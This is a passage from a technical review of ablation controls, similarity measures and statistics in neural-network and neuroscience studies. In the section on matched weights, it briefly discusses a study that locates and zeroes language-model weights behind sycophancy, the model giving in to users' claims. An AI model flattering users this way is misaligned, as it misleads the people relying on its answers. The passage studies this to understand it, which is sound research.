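In the random-weight network without a shared direction, any two sets of units with the same energy share give about the same similarity. This suggests testing whether size explains everything by comparing the chosen units with a magnitude-matched random set. If the chosen units still have a much larger effect than the matched set, they must differ in something besides size.

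This control can fail when researchers choose the units by size, because the remaining units, even together, can't match a set that holds more than half the energy. With *s* = 1, the top 2.3% of units already hold half the energy, and the top 13% hold 81%, which leaves only 19% for all the others. The control therefore works best when researchers choose units for some other reason and then match them for size.

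For a plain ranking by magnitude, one could plot the ranked and random curves against energy share rather than the number of units. In the random-weight network, the two curves would coincide. If ranked sets scored well above random sets with the same energy, the large units would contribute more than their size explains.

Three studies from 2026 use matched controls, each matching a different quantity. An effect passes this kind of control only if ablating the chosen units does clearly more damage than ablating the matched ones, and the measure of damage isn't biased towards the chosen units from the start.

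#### Weights of similar size

Shapira and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then matched each of their 1,000 chosen weights with a random weight from the same group in the same matrix.

Zeroing the matched weights changed the rate of giving in by at most half a percentage point across 12 test conditions in each of two models. In Llama, zeroing the chosen weights lowered the rate by 17 to 36 points. General abilities stayed close to normal after zeroing either set, so the chosen weights weren't just ones that break the model.

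This is strong evidence that the number, location and approximate size of the weights don't explain the effect. However, the largest tenth of a matrix can include weights of quite different sizes. If the chosen weights were mostly at the extreme end of that group, their matches would tend to be smaller. Dividing the largest tenth more finely would rule this out. The control also doesn't match the activity that passes through the weights, so a chosen weight could still carry a much larger signal than its match.

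#### Features of similar strength

The other two studies use *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a language model's hidden state as a sum of relatively few *features* from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has a strength, which corresponds to a unit's response, and a fixed direction. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its strength times its direction from the hidden state.

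In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. They ablated each feature and measured the change in the model's *logit* for that word, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. For comparison, they ablated random features from the same autoencoder, limited to those with an average strength, when active, within a factor of two of the original feature's.

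Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers. To check whether strength explained this, Cho and colleagues divided the features in one model into four groups by strength. They measured the difference from the controls on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means the single-word feature always does more damage. The weakest group scored 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, and the strongest scored 0.69 to 0.83. So the effect exists at every strength, but it is considerably larger for the strongest features than for the weakest.

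Matching controls to within a factor of two is loose, because a control half as strong has only a quarter of the energy. But this probably doesn't explain the result. In Gemma-2-2B with one of its autoencoders, the median single-word feature lowered the logit by 0.0024 and the median control by 0.00006, a forty-fold difference. Both effects are tiny, though, since even the larger one lowers the odds of the word by about a quarter of one percent.

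A bigger problem is that Cho and colleagues scored every control on the word that belonged to the single-word feature. A control that responds to dates, for example, is unlikely to affect "Manhattan", even if the model relies on it heavily for dates. The experiment therefore shows that "Manhattan" features matter for "Manhattan", but not that they matter more than other features of equal strength. Comparing the damage to all the model's predictions would be fairer.

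Cho and colleagues tried a harder control, ablating the features whose directions were closest to the word's input vector. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features. The controls did 69% as much damage, even though their directions were still much less aligned with the word. In a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, they did only 7% as much. The single-word features did significantly more damage in eight of the nine layers tested, but the size of the difference varied greatly by layer and model.

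#### Sets that take away as much

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the mouse study, matched the total amount removed in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They tested whether a model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, draws on the same features as its direct answer to a question. They ran each model with and without the reasoning, found the features active at the answer position in both runs, and ablated these shared features from the run without reasoning. They then measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer.

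The control set contains features that were active only in the direct run, added in random order until the vector to subtract was about as long as the one for the shared features. A second set contains the strongest features in the direct run, as many as there were shared features. The table gives the average drop in probability from ablating each set on LogiQA (logic questions) and ARC-Easy (science questions).

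| Model | LogiQA, length-matched random | LogiQA, strongest | ARC-Easy, length-matched random | ARC-Easy, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.156 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.110 | 0.530 | 0.066 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.141 | 0.678 | 0.139 | 0.935 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.076 | 0.494 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.052 | 0.378 | 0.069 | 0.819 |

The shared features did about as much damage as the strongest ones. The researchers describe the effects of the random sets as close to zero, but this seems to understate the effect in Llama, where the random set did nearly half as much damage as the strongest features on ARC-Easy. In Qwen3-1.7B it did less than a tenth as much. Size alone might therefore explain a good part of the effect in Llama, but little of it in most of the other models.

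The experiment shows less clearly why the shared features matter. The researchers conclude that being reused in the reasoning is as important as being strong, because the two ways of choosing features lead to similar damage. But the shared set and the strongest set probably overlap heavily, in which case we would expect similar results. Comparing shared and unshared features of the same individual strength would be more informative, because matching only the total length allows the random set to contain many weak features in place of a few strong ones.

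They also ran a keep test, replacing the hidden state with only the part rebuilt from the shared features. This recovered essentially all of the answer's probability in every model. Random sets of equally many active features recovered only about 8% to 13% in Qwen3-8B, but 92% to 94% in Llama. The Llama figures may be high because the autoencoder adds the same vector to its output whichever features it uses. If Llama's answer depends heavily on that vector, every random set would recover most of the probability, much as in the example with a shared direction.

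A last experiment examined whether the same features matter for every question. The researchers identified the features that occurred in more than 90% of the questions and ablated only the others. In both Qwen models, the full effect remained, so the features that mattered changed from question to question. In Llama, on LogiQA, the drop in probability shrank from 0.20 to 0.06, while ablating only the ten common features gave a drop of 0.13. A small fixed set seems to account for much of the effect there, although features that occur in nearly every question may have more to do with the multiple-choice format than with the content.

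### Other ways to rank units

A unit's rank by response size can change even when the network's output doesn't. If one halves a unit's response and doubles its outgoing weight vector, the output stays the same, but the unit falls in the ranking. Multiplying each response by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector corrects for this. The result measures the size of the unit's contribution to the next step, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that contribution.

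A score based on gradients takes this into account. The loss here is low when the model gives a certain answer a high probability, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as one number in the network changes. Shapira and colleagues score a weight *w* by

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w},$$

where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer. This estimates how much the loss would rise if they set the weight to zero. One can score a unit in the same way by replacing *w* with its response. A unit with a response of 10 and a gradient of −0.01 then scores 0.1, while a unit with a response of 2 and a gradient of −0.5 scores 1. Magnitude would put them in the opposite order.

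A gradient score can also depend on the task. When Shapira and colleagues chose weights for a related behaviour, accepting claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights chosen in Llama were also chosen for sycophancy. When they used trivia questions that involved no outside claims, only 1% were. Ranking by size would have chosen the same weights for all three tasks, since a weight's size doesn't depend on the task.

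However, the gradient describes small changes to one number at a time, while the experiment sets many numbers to zero at once. Shapira and colleagues point out that two weights with small scores can have a large effect together, and two with large scores can be partly redundant. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in a small Llama model are an extreme case of this redundancy.

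Meyes and colleagues compared the size of a neuron's response with its selectivity for one class and with the change in accuracy when they ablated it. The three measures picked out different groups of neurons. The neurons most selective for a class weren't always the most active for it, and ablating a few neurons improved accuracy on one class. The researchers conclude that none of the three measures is enough alone to show a neuron's importance. Their evidence is fairly informal, since they compared coloured maps by eye. They also measured activity on a single example picture but the change in accuracy on every test picture of the class, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of example.

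Response size still has some value as a first guess. Removing the strongest features did the most damage in both autoencoder studies, and Hayne and colleagues found that activity helped identify the image-network units that mattered most. But in large language models, ranking by activity missed the few critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found with a different ranking. It therefore makes sense to repeat the ablation with at least one other ranking before concluding that the most active units are the ones that matter.

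## What does a similarity of 0.9 mean?

The height of a ranked curve depends on the similarity measure as well as the order of the units. The eight-unit example used cosine similarity and the mouse study used SSIM, and 0.9 on one isn't equivalent to 0.9 on the other. Klabunde and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 measures, point out that a score between the minimum and the maximum usually has no direct interpretation. To interpret a score, it helps to know which changes don't affect it and what score a map with no information would get.

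### Cosine similarity and SSIM

For two vectors **a** and **b**, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the score, so a map that has faded to a tenth of its strength still scores 1. A cosine of 0.9 also reflects a sizable difference between the vectors. In the eight-unit example, it would correspond to an energy share of 0.81. The missing part would have the other 19% of the squared length, so it would be √0.19, or 0.44, times as long as the full vector.

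SSIM compares two maps in small windows and averages the results. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give the three terms for a window in which the maps have means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance σ₁₂:

$$\text{brightness}=\frac{2m_1m_2+C_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+C_1},\quad \text{contrast}=\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2+C_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+C_2},\quad \text{structure}=\frac{\sigma_{12}+C_3}{\sigma_1\sigma_2+C_3}.$$

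The window's score is the product of the three terms. The constants prevent division by zero. The usual choices are C₁ = (0.01*L*)², C₂ = (0.03*L*)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where *L* is the range of possible values, such as 255 for an ordinary digital image.

A patch with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. If every value falls by a fifth, the mean becomes 4, the variance becomes 3.2, and the covariance with the original is 4. If the constants are small enough to ignore, the brightness term is 40/41, the contrast term is 8/8.2, and the structure term is 4/√(5 × 3.2), which equals 1. SSIM is the product of the three, about 0.95. The structure term is a correlation, so weakening every value by the same proportion doesn't lower it, and the other two terms fall slowly at first. The patch could fade to 72% of its original strength before SSIM dropped below 0.9.

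The table compares the original patch with this one and four others, using very small constants.

| Second patch | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 (weaker by a fifth) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (half strength) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 8, 6 (neighbours swapped) | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (flat) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
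| −2, −4, −6, −8 (signs reversed) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The flat patch has lost all the detail, but its cosine with the original is still 0.91 because both patches have a large average. Its SSIM is 0. The patch with reversed signs has a perfect SSIM because the two minus signs cancel. This can't happen with photographs, whose pixels are never negative, but a network's feature map may well contain negative numbers.

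The constants can also change the score greatly. If someone leaves *L* at 255 when scoring these patches, C₂ is 58.5, far larger than the patch's variance of 5, and the flat patch scores 58.5/63.5, or 0.92, instead of 0. Wang and colleagues don't state the constants or the range they used for the mouse maps, so a reader would have to look in their code.

### CKA and RSA

Cosine and SSIM compare two maps entry by entry. RSA and CKA compare how each representation relates the inputs to one another. In RSA, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, the researcher measures how different the activity patterns are for each pair of inputs and puts the results in a square table with zeros on the diagonal. The researcher then makes the same kind of table for a second representation and correlates the two tables. *Representational geometry* points out that this avoids having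 to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing networks. Let *X* and *Y* be two tables of responses, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

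where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables of dot products, one for each representation, in which every entry is the dot product of the responses to a pair of inputs.

The next table shows what happens to each score when one of two identical representations changes. The RSA column is for the version that uses straight-line distances between patterns and a rank correlation between the two distance tables.

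| Change | Cosine | SSIM | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every response | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Add the same amount to every response | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
| Reverse every sign | Falls to −1 | Can stay near 1 | Same | Same |
| Reorder the units | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply one unit's responses by ten | Changes | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |

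Rotating the response space also leaves CKA and this form of RSA unchanged. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a rotation preserves every dot product and distance, while uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, which cancels in the last step of the calculation.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score also ignores stretching along individual directions, it gives the same result for every representation with at least as many independent units as inputs. With 280 test images, almost any 280 of the mouse's 10,000 neurons would then count as a perfect match. This is a reason to count stretching as a difference, even though the next layer can compensate for it.

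CKA avoids this problem by giving more weight to directions with more variance, but a direction can have more variance merely because units are repeated. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplicating units can drive CKA towards zero. For example, if a population has 100 unrelated units of equal variance, adding more and more copies of one unit lowers CKA with the original population towards 0.1, although the copies neither add nor remove information.

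The same weighting makes CKA insensitive to losing weak components. Suppose the first principal component holds 80% of the variance and 20 others hold 1% each. Deleting all 20 leaves CKA at

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2+20\times0.01^2}}\approx0.998.$$

A fifth of the variance is gone, but the score has hardly changed because it depends on the squares of the components' variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive this dependence in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They confirm it on recordings from five experiments with monkeys by replacing one component at a time with noise of the same variance.

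### The reference and the floor

The vertical axis of a keep test shows similarity to the full population's map, not to the stimulus. In the mouse study, the full population's map and the image's map agree only at an average SSIM of 0.655 to 0.757. A reduced set that scores 0.9 against the full population's map could be closer to the image's map than the full population is, or much further away.

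The range can be wide, as an example with cosine similarity shows. If the reduced map has a similarity of 0.9 to the full map (an angle of about 26°), and the full map has a similarity of 0.7 to the image's map (about 46°), the angle between the reduced map and the image's map can be anything from about 20° to 71°. Their similarity can therefore be anything from 0.94 down to 0.32.

The bottom of the axis also needs care, because an uninformative map rarely scores 0. In *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022) compared an image of a climate model's surface temperatures with deliberately bad substitutes. A map with the average temperature everywhere had an SSIM of 0.904, a map that swapped hot and cold had 0.849, and a map of all zeros had 0.728. With a threshold of 0.9, the average map would have passed as a good reconstruction.

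Temperature changes gradually from place to place, so most windows have little variance and the constants largely determine the score. Baker and colleagues then computed the score directly on the data, after rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, rounding them to 256 levels and making the constants much smaller. The average map's score fell to 0.0002 and the exchanged map's to −0.70. The score of a heavily compressed map with visible flaws fell from 0.93 to 0.44.

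A keep test has two useful floors: the score with no units kept, and the average score between full-population maps for different inputs. The second measures how much all the maps have in common. If maps for different images match at 0.85, a reduced set that scores 0.9 has covered only a third of the distance from 0.85 to 1.

In the mouse network, silencing every neuron might still produce a reasonable-looking map. By the paper's equations, the last stage would receive only zeros, so its output would depend only on its own fixed numbers and be the same for every image. That output could be close to the average map. Wang and colleagues give no figure for either floor. In their appendix, they compare every image map with every neural map by cosine similarity and find that matching pairs score highest. This confirms that the maps differ but doesn't give an SSIM floor for the ablation.

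### Moving the threshold

A threshold fraction also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. The table illustrates this with two imaginary networks in which cosine similarity is the square root of the energy share. The first has many units with log-normal responses and *s* = 1, as in the random-weight calculation. The second has 100 units, with 70% of the energy in one unit and the rest split equally among the other 99.

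| Threshold | Log-normal network, ranked | Log-normal network, random | One giant unit, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 64% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 81% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 90% | 68% |

In the log-normal network, a random set needs about 13 times as many units as a ranked set to reach a similarity of 0.8, but fewer than 4 times as many to reach 0.95. The network with the giant unit looks more concentrated than the log-normal network at a threshold of 0.8 but much less concentrated at 0.9. Both results are correct because the two networks' ranked curves cross.

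There is no standard threshold for a good similarity score. Cloos and colleagues gradually adjusted random numbers to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys, and tested along the way how well a decoder could read the details of the monkeys' task from them. For one dataset, the score at which the decoder recovered 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. With one version of the Procrustes score, that threshold was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another.

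The area between the ranked and random curves is safer than a threshold fraction because it doesn't require a threshold. In the eight-unit example, it is about 0.29 on a plot where both axes run from 0 to 1. But the area can hide the shape of the curves. The two networks in the table both have an area of about 0.3, even though their ranked curves are very different. It is better to publish the whole curves, with the area as a summary and the floor marked on the plot.

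### When a few large values dominate

Language models give an extreme example of a poor reconstruction with a high score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the hidden states of ten models. Reconstructions are usually scored by the share of variance they explain. But massive activations, the huge values that Sun and colleagues described, can put nearly all the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

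For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first component. Both figures can be true because the variance outside that component is only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of it leaves about 0.04% of the total unexplained.

More generally, let $w_1$ be the first component's share of the variance. If the reconstruction gets that component almost exactly right, then

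$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B the ratio is about 890. In the vision model DINOv2-base, the first component holds 96.2% of the variance, so the ratio is about 26. The autoencoders missed 1.3% of that model's variance overall but 34.3% of the variance outside the first component. When Delisle and Tan used versions of the model with extra register tokens, which can hold the large values, the first component's share fell to about 4% and the two scores were nearly equal.

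The same thing can happen in a keep test, as it did with the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. One solution is to plot a second curve after removing the first component from both the full and the reduced representation. Leaving out the first text position is simpler but doesn't always work. It lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

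Removing the first component could be a mistake in the mouse study, because the leading components seem to hold useful information. Wang and colleagues found that a few components account for most of the variation in the feature maps, and that these maps mainly capture the coarse layout of each image. The correct image ranked first 4.8% of the time in mice that saw images with this coarse structure filtered out, and 32.9% of the time in mice that saw images reduced to eight dimensions, which keep the coarse structure but lose the detail. Plotting the similarity curve with and without the first component would show how much of the 0.9 comes from it.

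### What small samples lose

Small sets of neurons also tend to preserve the strongest principal components and lose the rest, even when no neuron matters more than the others. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) attribute this to sampling noise. Each component corresponds to a pattern of responses across the inputs. When researchers record only some of the neurons, chance differences between those neurons add noise to every pattern. Strong patterns remain recognizable, but a weak pattern mixes with others of similar strength until no single pattern in the sample resembles it.

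In the simplest case, one component has ℓ times the variance of each of the others. With *P* inputs and *N* neurons, the sample recovers its pattern only if

$$\ell>1+\sqrt{P/N}.$$

Above that limit, the sample's pattern matches the true one more closely as *N* increases. The table gives the match as a squared cosine, for 200 inputs and a large population.

| Neurons sampled | Smallest ℓ that the sample can recover | Match for ℓ = 10 | Match for ℓ = 3 |
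|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6 | 0.53 | About 0 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

With 30 neurons, the stronger component is still recognisable but the weaker one has disappeared. CKA gives most weight to the strong components, so the similarity score can recover early while much of the weaker structure is still missing.

Sampling only some neurons can even change which of two models looks more like a brain. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, with 200 inputs. Model 1 resembled the brain mainly in the first three components, and model 2 mainly in the next three. They scored each model by the overlap between its ten leading components and the brain's. Model 2 scored higher with the full population, but with only 30 neurons, the components it shared with the brain blurred much more than those model 1 shared, and model 1 scored higher.

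Their method for correcting this bias estimates how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next and uses this to work out how much overlap the sampling has hidden. In a simulation where the true similarity was 1, it gave an estimate close to 1 from about 20 neurons. On recordings from the monkey visual area V2, limited to 20 of 103 neurons, it consistently raised the estimated similarity between the models and the brain.

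A random curve compares a sample with the population it came from, so this blurring alone may cause part of its slow rise. The theory fits some populations better than others, because Kang and colleagues treat each sampled neuron as a random mixture of the whole population, whereas a random ablation keeps actual neurons. If a few very active neurons hold the strongest component, most small random sets will miss those neurons and lose that component first.

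### Plotting accuracy beside similarity

A similarity score can stay high while a network loses information it needs. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change in similarity as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

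By that standard, CKA detected no change until 97% of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance detected the change earlier, when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%. Similarly, on one of their monkey datasets, Cloos and colleagues could raise CKA almost to 1 without the decoder ever doing as well as it did on the real recordings.

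It therefore makes sense to plot a functional measure, such as decoding or retrieval accuracy, alongside similarity on the same horizontal axis. One functional measure may not be enough, since Qwen3-8B could still predict ordinary text after losing the neurons it needed to answer benchmark questions. The choice of measure also affects where a curve levels off. Bertram and colleagues found that scores saturate at 5% of neurons, but that figure applies only to the scores they used.

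For the mouse study, the natural measure is retrieval accuracy among the 280 test images, using the same reduced sets of neurons that produce the SSIM curve. Guessing gives 0.36% and the full population gives 36.8%, so both ends of the scale are easy to interpret.

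## What can repeated random samples establish?

The random curve in an ablation test is an average over repeated draws, and this average can rise smoothly even when all but one of the units are useless. Lebedev demonstrated this with simulated neurons whose firing rates combined a signal with noise specific to each neuron and noise shared by the whole population. Lebedev trained a linear decoder to recover the signal from ten minutes of activity, then scored it by the correlation between the decoded and true signals over another ten minutes.

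In one simulated population, a single neuron out of 50 carried the signal and the other 49 produced only noise. The average score still rose gradually with sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include the neuron that carries the signal. Populations with two and with five signal-carrying neurons gave similar curves.

### What the average hides

Suppose 5 of 50 units are informative and a researcher draws 10 at random. The draw misses all five only if they are all among the 40 units left behind. The first informative unit is left behind with probability 40/50. If it is, 39 of the other 49 units are also left behind, so the probability for the second is 39/49, and so on:

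$$P(\text{none drawn})=\frac{40}{50}\cdot\frac{39}{49}\cdot\frac{38}{48}\cdot\frac{37}{47}\cdot\frac{36}{46}\approx0.31.$$

The draw therefore includes at least one informative unit about 69% of the time. The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Units drawn from 50 | 1 informative unit | 2 informative units | 5 informative units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 69% |
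| 20 | 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 30 | 60% | 84% | 99% |

Suppose only one of the 50 units is informative, and the decoder scores 0.8 when the sample includes it and 0 otherwise. Samples of 10 then average 0.16, but four in five score 0 and the rest score 0.8. As the sample size grows, the average rises smoothly, while the median stays at 0 until the sample holds half the population and then jumps to 0.8. If all 50 units were equally weak, the average would also rise smoothly, but the individual samples would cluster around it. Plotting every draw as a dot distinguishes the two cases.

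Lebedev recommends adding a ranked curve and a plot of each neuron's own contribution, which one can measure by running the decoder on that neuron alone. When only one neuron carries the signal, the ranked curve reaches roughly its full height at the first step. In simulated populations of 50, 500 and 5,000 neurons with a wider mix of good and poor ones, the best 30 to 50 neurons did nearly as well as the whole population.

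Scoring neurons one at a time can miss neurons that help only in combination. If neuron A responds with signal plus noise and neuron B with the same noise alone, B scores zero by itself, but subtracting B from A leaves the pure signal. Lebedev makes this point and also notes that the best neurons for decoding hand position may not be the best for grip force. A ranking is therefore specific to the quantity the researcher decodes.

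### Samples that share most of their members

Two random samples of *k* units from a population of *N* have, on average, a fraction *k*/*N* of their members in common. This overlap makes the scores of large samples look more consistent than they would be with fresh neurons. If a sample's score behaves like the average of its units' individual contributions, and those contributions have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the score is

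$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{N-1}}.$$

The second factor, the effect of the overlap, is 0.996 for samples of 40 from 5,000 neurons, so it hardly matters there. For samples of 40 from 50 it is 0.45, which makes the band around the curve less than half as wide as it should be for predicting the result with 40 other neurons. The band vanishes at *k* = *N*, whatever the neurons are like.

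Whether this is an error depends on which units the question is about. A researcher who ablates a language model can draw from every unit in it, so the narrowing band correctly describes that model. Recorded neurons are only a small sample of a brain area, and the band does not account for the neurons that the electrodes missed.

Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026) limited their sample sizes for this reason in *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*. They recorded from the frontal eye field, an area involved in attention and eye movements, in two monkeys. They sorted the neurons into a fast class, whose spontaneous activity stays correlated with itself for about 25 milliseconds, and a slow class, whose activity stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds. To compare how well each class indicates a stimulus's location, they drew samples of 3 to 120 neurons,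 citing Lebedev for the upper limit.

The cap reduces the overlap between random samples, but the pools held only 141 to 190 neurons. At 120 neurons, two samples from the smallest pool still share about 85% of their members on average, compared with 63% for the largest. The bands for the fast and slow classes therefore shrink by different amounts. A cap of a tenth of the smallest pool would nearly remove the problem, but the curve would stop at 14 neurons.

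### How many draws?

A few draws are enough to estimate an average when the scores vary little. The standard error of an average over *m* draws is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*m*. Wang and colleagues used ten draws for the mouse data, so their standard error is about a third of the standard deviation.

Showing that a chosen set is unusual takes more. The usual measure is a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the chosen set were just another random set. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the correct formula for *m* random draws, *b* of which do at least as well as the chosen set:

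$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If the chosen set is no different from the *m* random sets, all *m* + 1 sets are equally likely to rank first, so the chosen set does so with probability 1/(*m* + 1). Ten draws can therefore never give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.091, however large the effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula under stated conditions and notes that counting the original arrangement as one of the draws gives the same result.

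The table shows the smallest possible p-value for several numbers of draws. If the chosen set beats every random set drawn, the last column gives the largest share of all possible random sets that could still match it, at 95% confidence.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest p-value | Share that could still match the chosen set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 26% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
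| 200 | 0.005 | 1.5% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.9% |

A common shortcut is to use *b*/*m*, which gives zero when no random set does as well. With ten draws and the usual 0.05 threshold, an ordinary set would then count as significant 9.1% of the time instead of 5%. The error becomes serious when researchers run many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero.

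Comparing ranked and random sets at ten sizes along an ablation curve means running ten tests, and a simple correction lowers the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.005. Reaching a p-value that low requires at least 199 random draws per size.

### When a few random sets do most of the damage

Wilam compared chosen and random sets of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. For each of many Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the 5% of neurons (7,373) that respond most to the construct compared with the same word in a comment, a string or another role. For sixteen constructs, Wilam zeroed the chosen neurons at positions where Python's grammar fixes what comes next and measured the rise in the model's loss, in *nats*. A rise of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 0.67.

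The table gives the median extra damage from ablating the chosen neurons, compared with the average of 200 size-matched random sets, at three points in training. The last column comes from a separate comparison with 320 random sets.

| Training text so far | Median extra loss (95% interval) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above every random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 nats (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
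| 83.9 billion | 0.25 nats (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The effect varies greatly between constructs. For "try", which starts a block of code that may fail, ablating the chosen neurons raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than ablating a random set. The intact model's loss there was 0.088 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 0.92 to about 0.002.

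The two right-hand columns show that, at the end of training, ablating the chosen neurons does more damage than the random average for nearly all the constructs, but more than every random set for only half. The few random sets that include critical neurons give the distribution of damage a long tail. The standard deviation of the damage kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it was not a useful basis for comparison.

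A made-up example shows why. Suppose 99% of random sets raise the loss by 0.1 nats and 1% raise it by 5, while the chosen set raises it by 0.5. A sample of ten random sets will include none of the 5-nat sets about 90% of the time. The standard deviation is then zero, so the chosen set appears to be infinitely many standard deviations above average. With thousands of draws, the average is about 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the chosen set is only 0.7 standard deviations above average and looks ordinary. Its rank is far more stable, since it does more damage than all ten sets in the small sample and about 99% of the sets in the large one.

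Using 320 sets was also just enough for constructs to pass. Testing 16 constructs gives 16 chances of a lucky result, so under the Holm correction, which Wilam applied, no construct can pass unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The lowest possible p-value with 320 sets is 1/321, or 0.003115, and all the constructs in the last column passed. With 200 sets, the lowest possible p-value would have been about 0.005, and no construct could have passed, however much damage its neurons did.

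For the whole group of constructs, Wilam used a sign test, which treats each construct as a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is 0.038, and the chance of at least 14 is 0.002. The test is a little too strict in one respect, because the long tail raises the random average above the typical random set, so an ordinary set would beat the average less than half the time. It is too lenient in another, because the constructs share many of their neurons and so aren't independent. The result for 14 of 16 would probably hold after both adjustments, but 12 of 16 is weaker evidence.

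Some critical units are so rare that even hundreds of draws would miss them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of including any of the 90 keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found. Llama-3.2-1B collapses only when all four neurons that Qin and colleagues identified are removed, and a random tenth of the model's neurons would include all four about once in 10,000 draws. A flat random removal curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has no critical units.

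### Draws, inputs and animals

Drawing more random samples reduces only the uncertainty that comes from which units were drawn. The uncertainty from using a limited set of inputs and only a few animals or models remains.

In the monkey study, for example, Soyuhos and colleagues measured how well the fast and slow neurons could be used to locate a single stimulus among 24 positions soon after it appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.31 for the fast neurons and 0.27 for the slow ones. They had drawn 500 samples at each size and combined these into 100 groups of five to get 100 scores for each class. A rank test comparing the two sets of scores gave a p-value of 2.56 × 10⁻³⁴.

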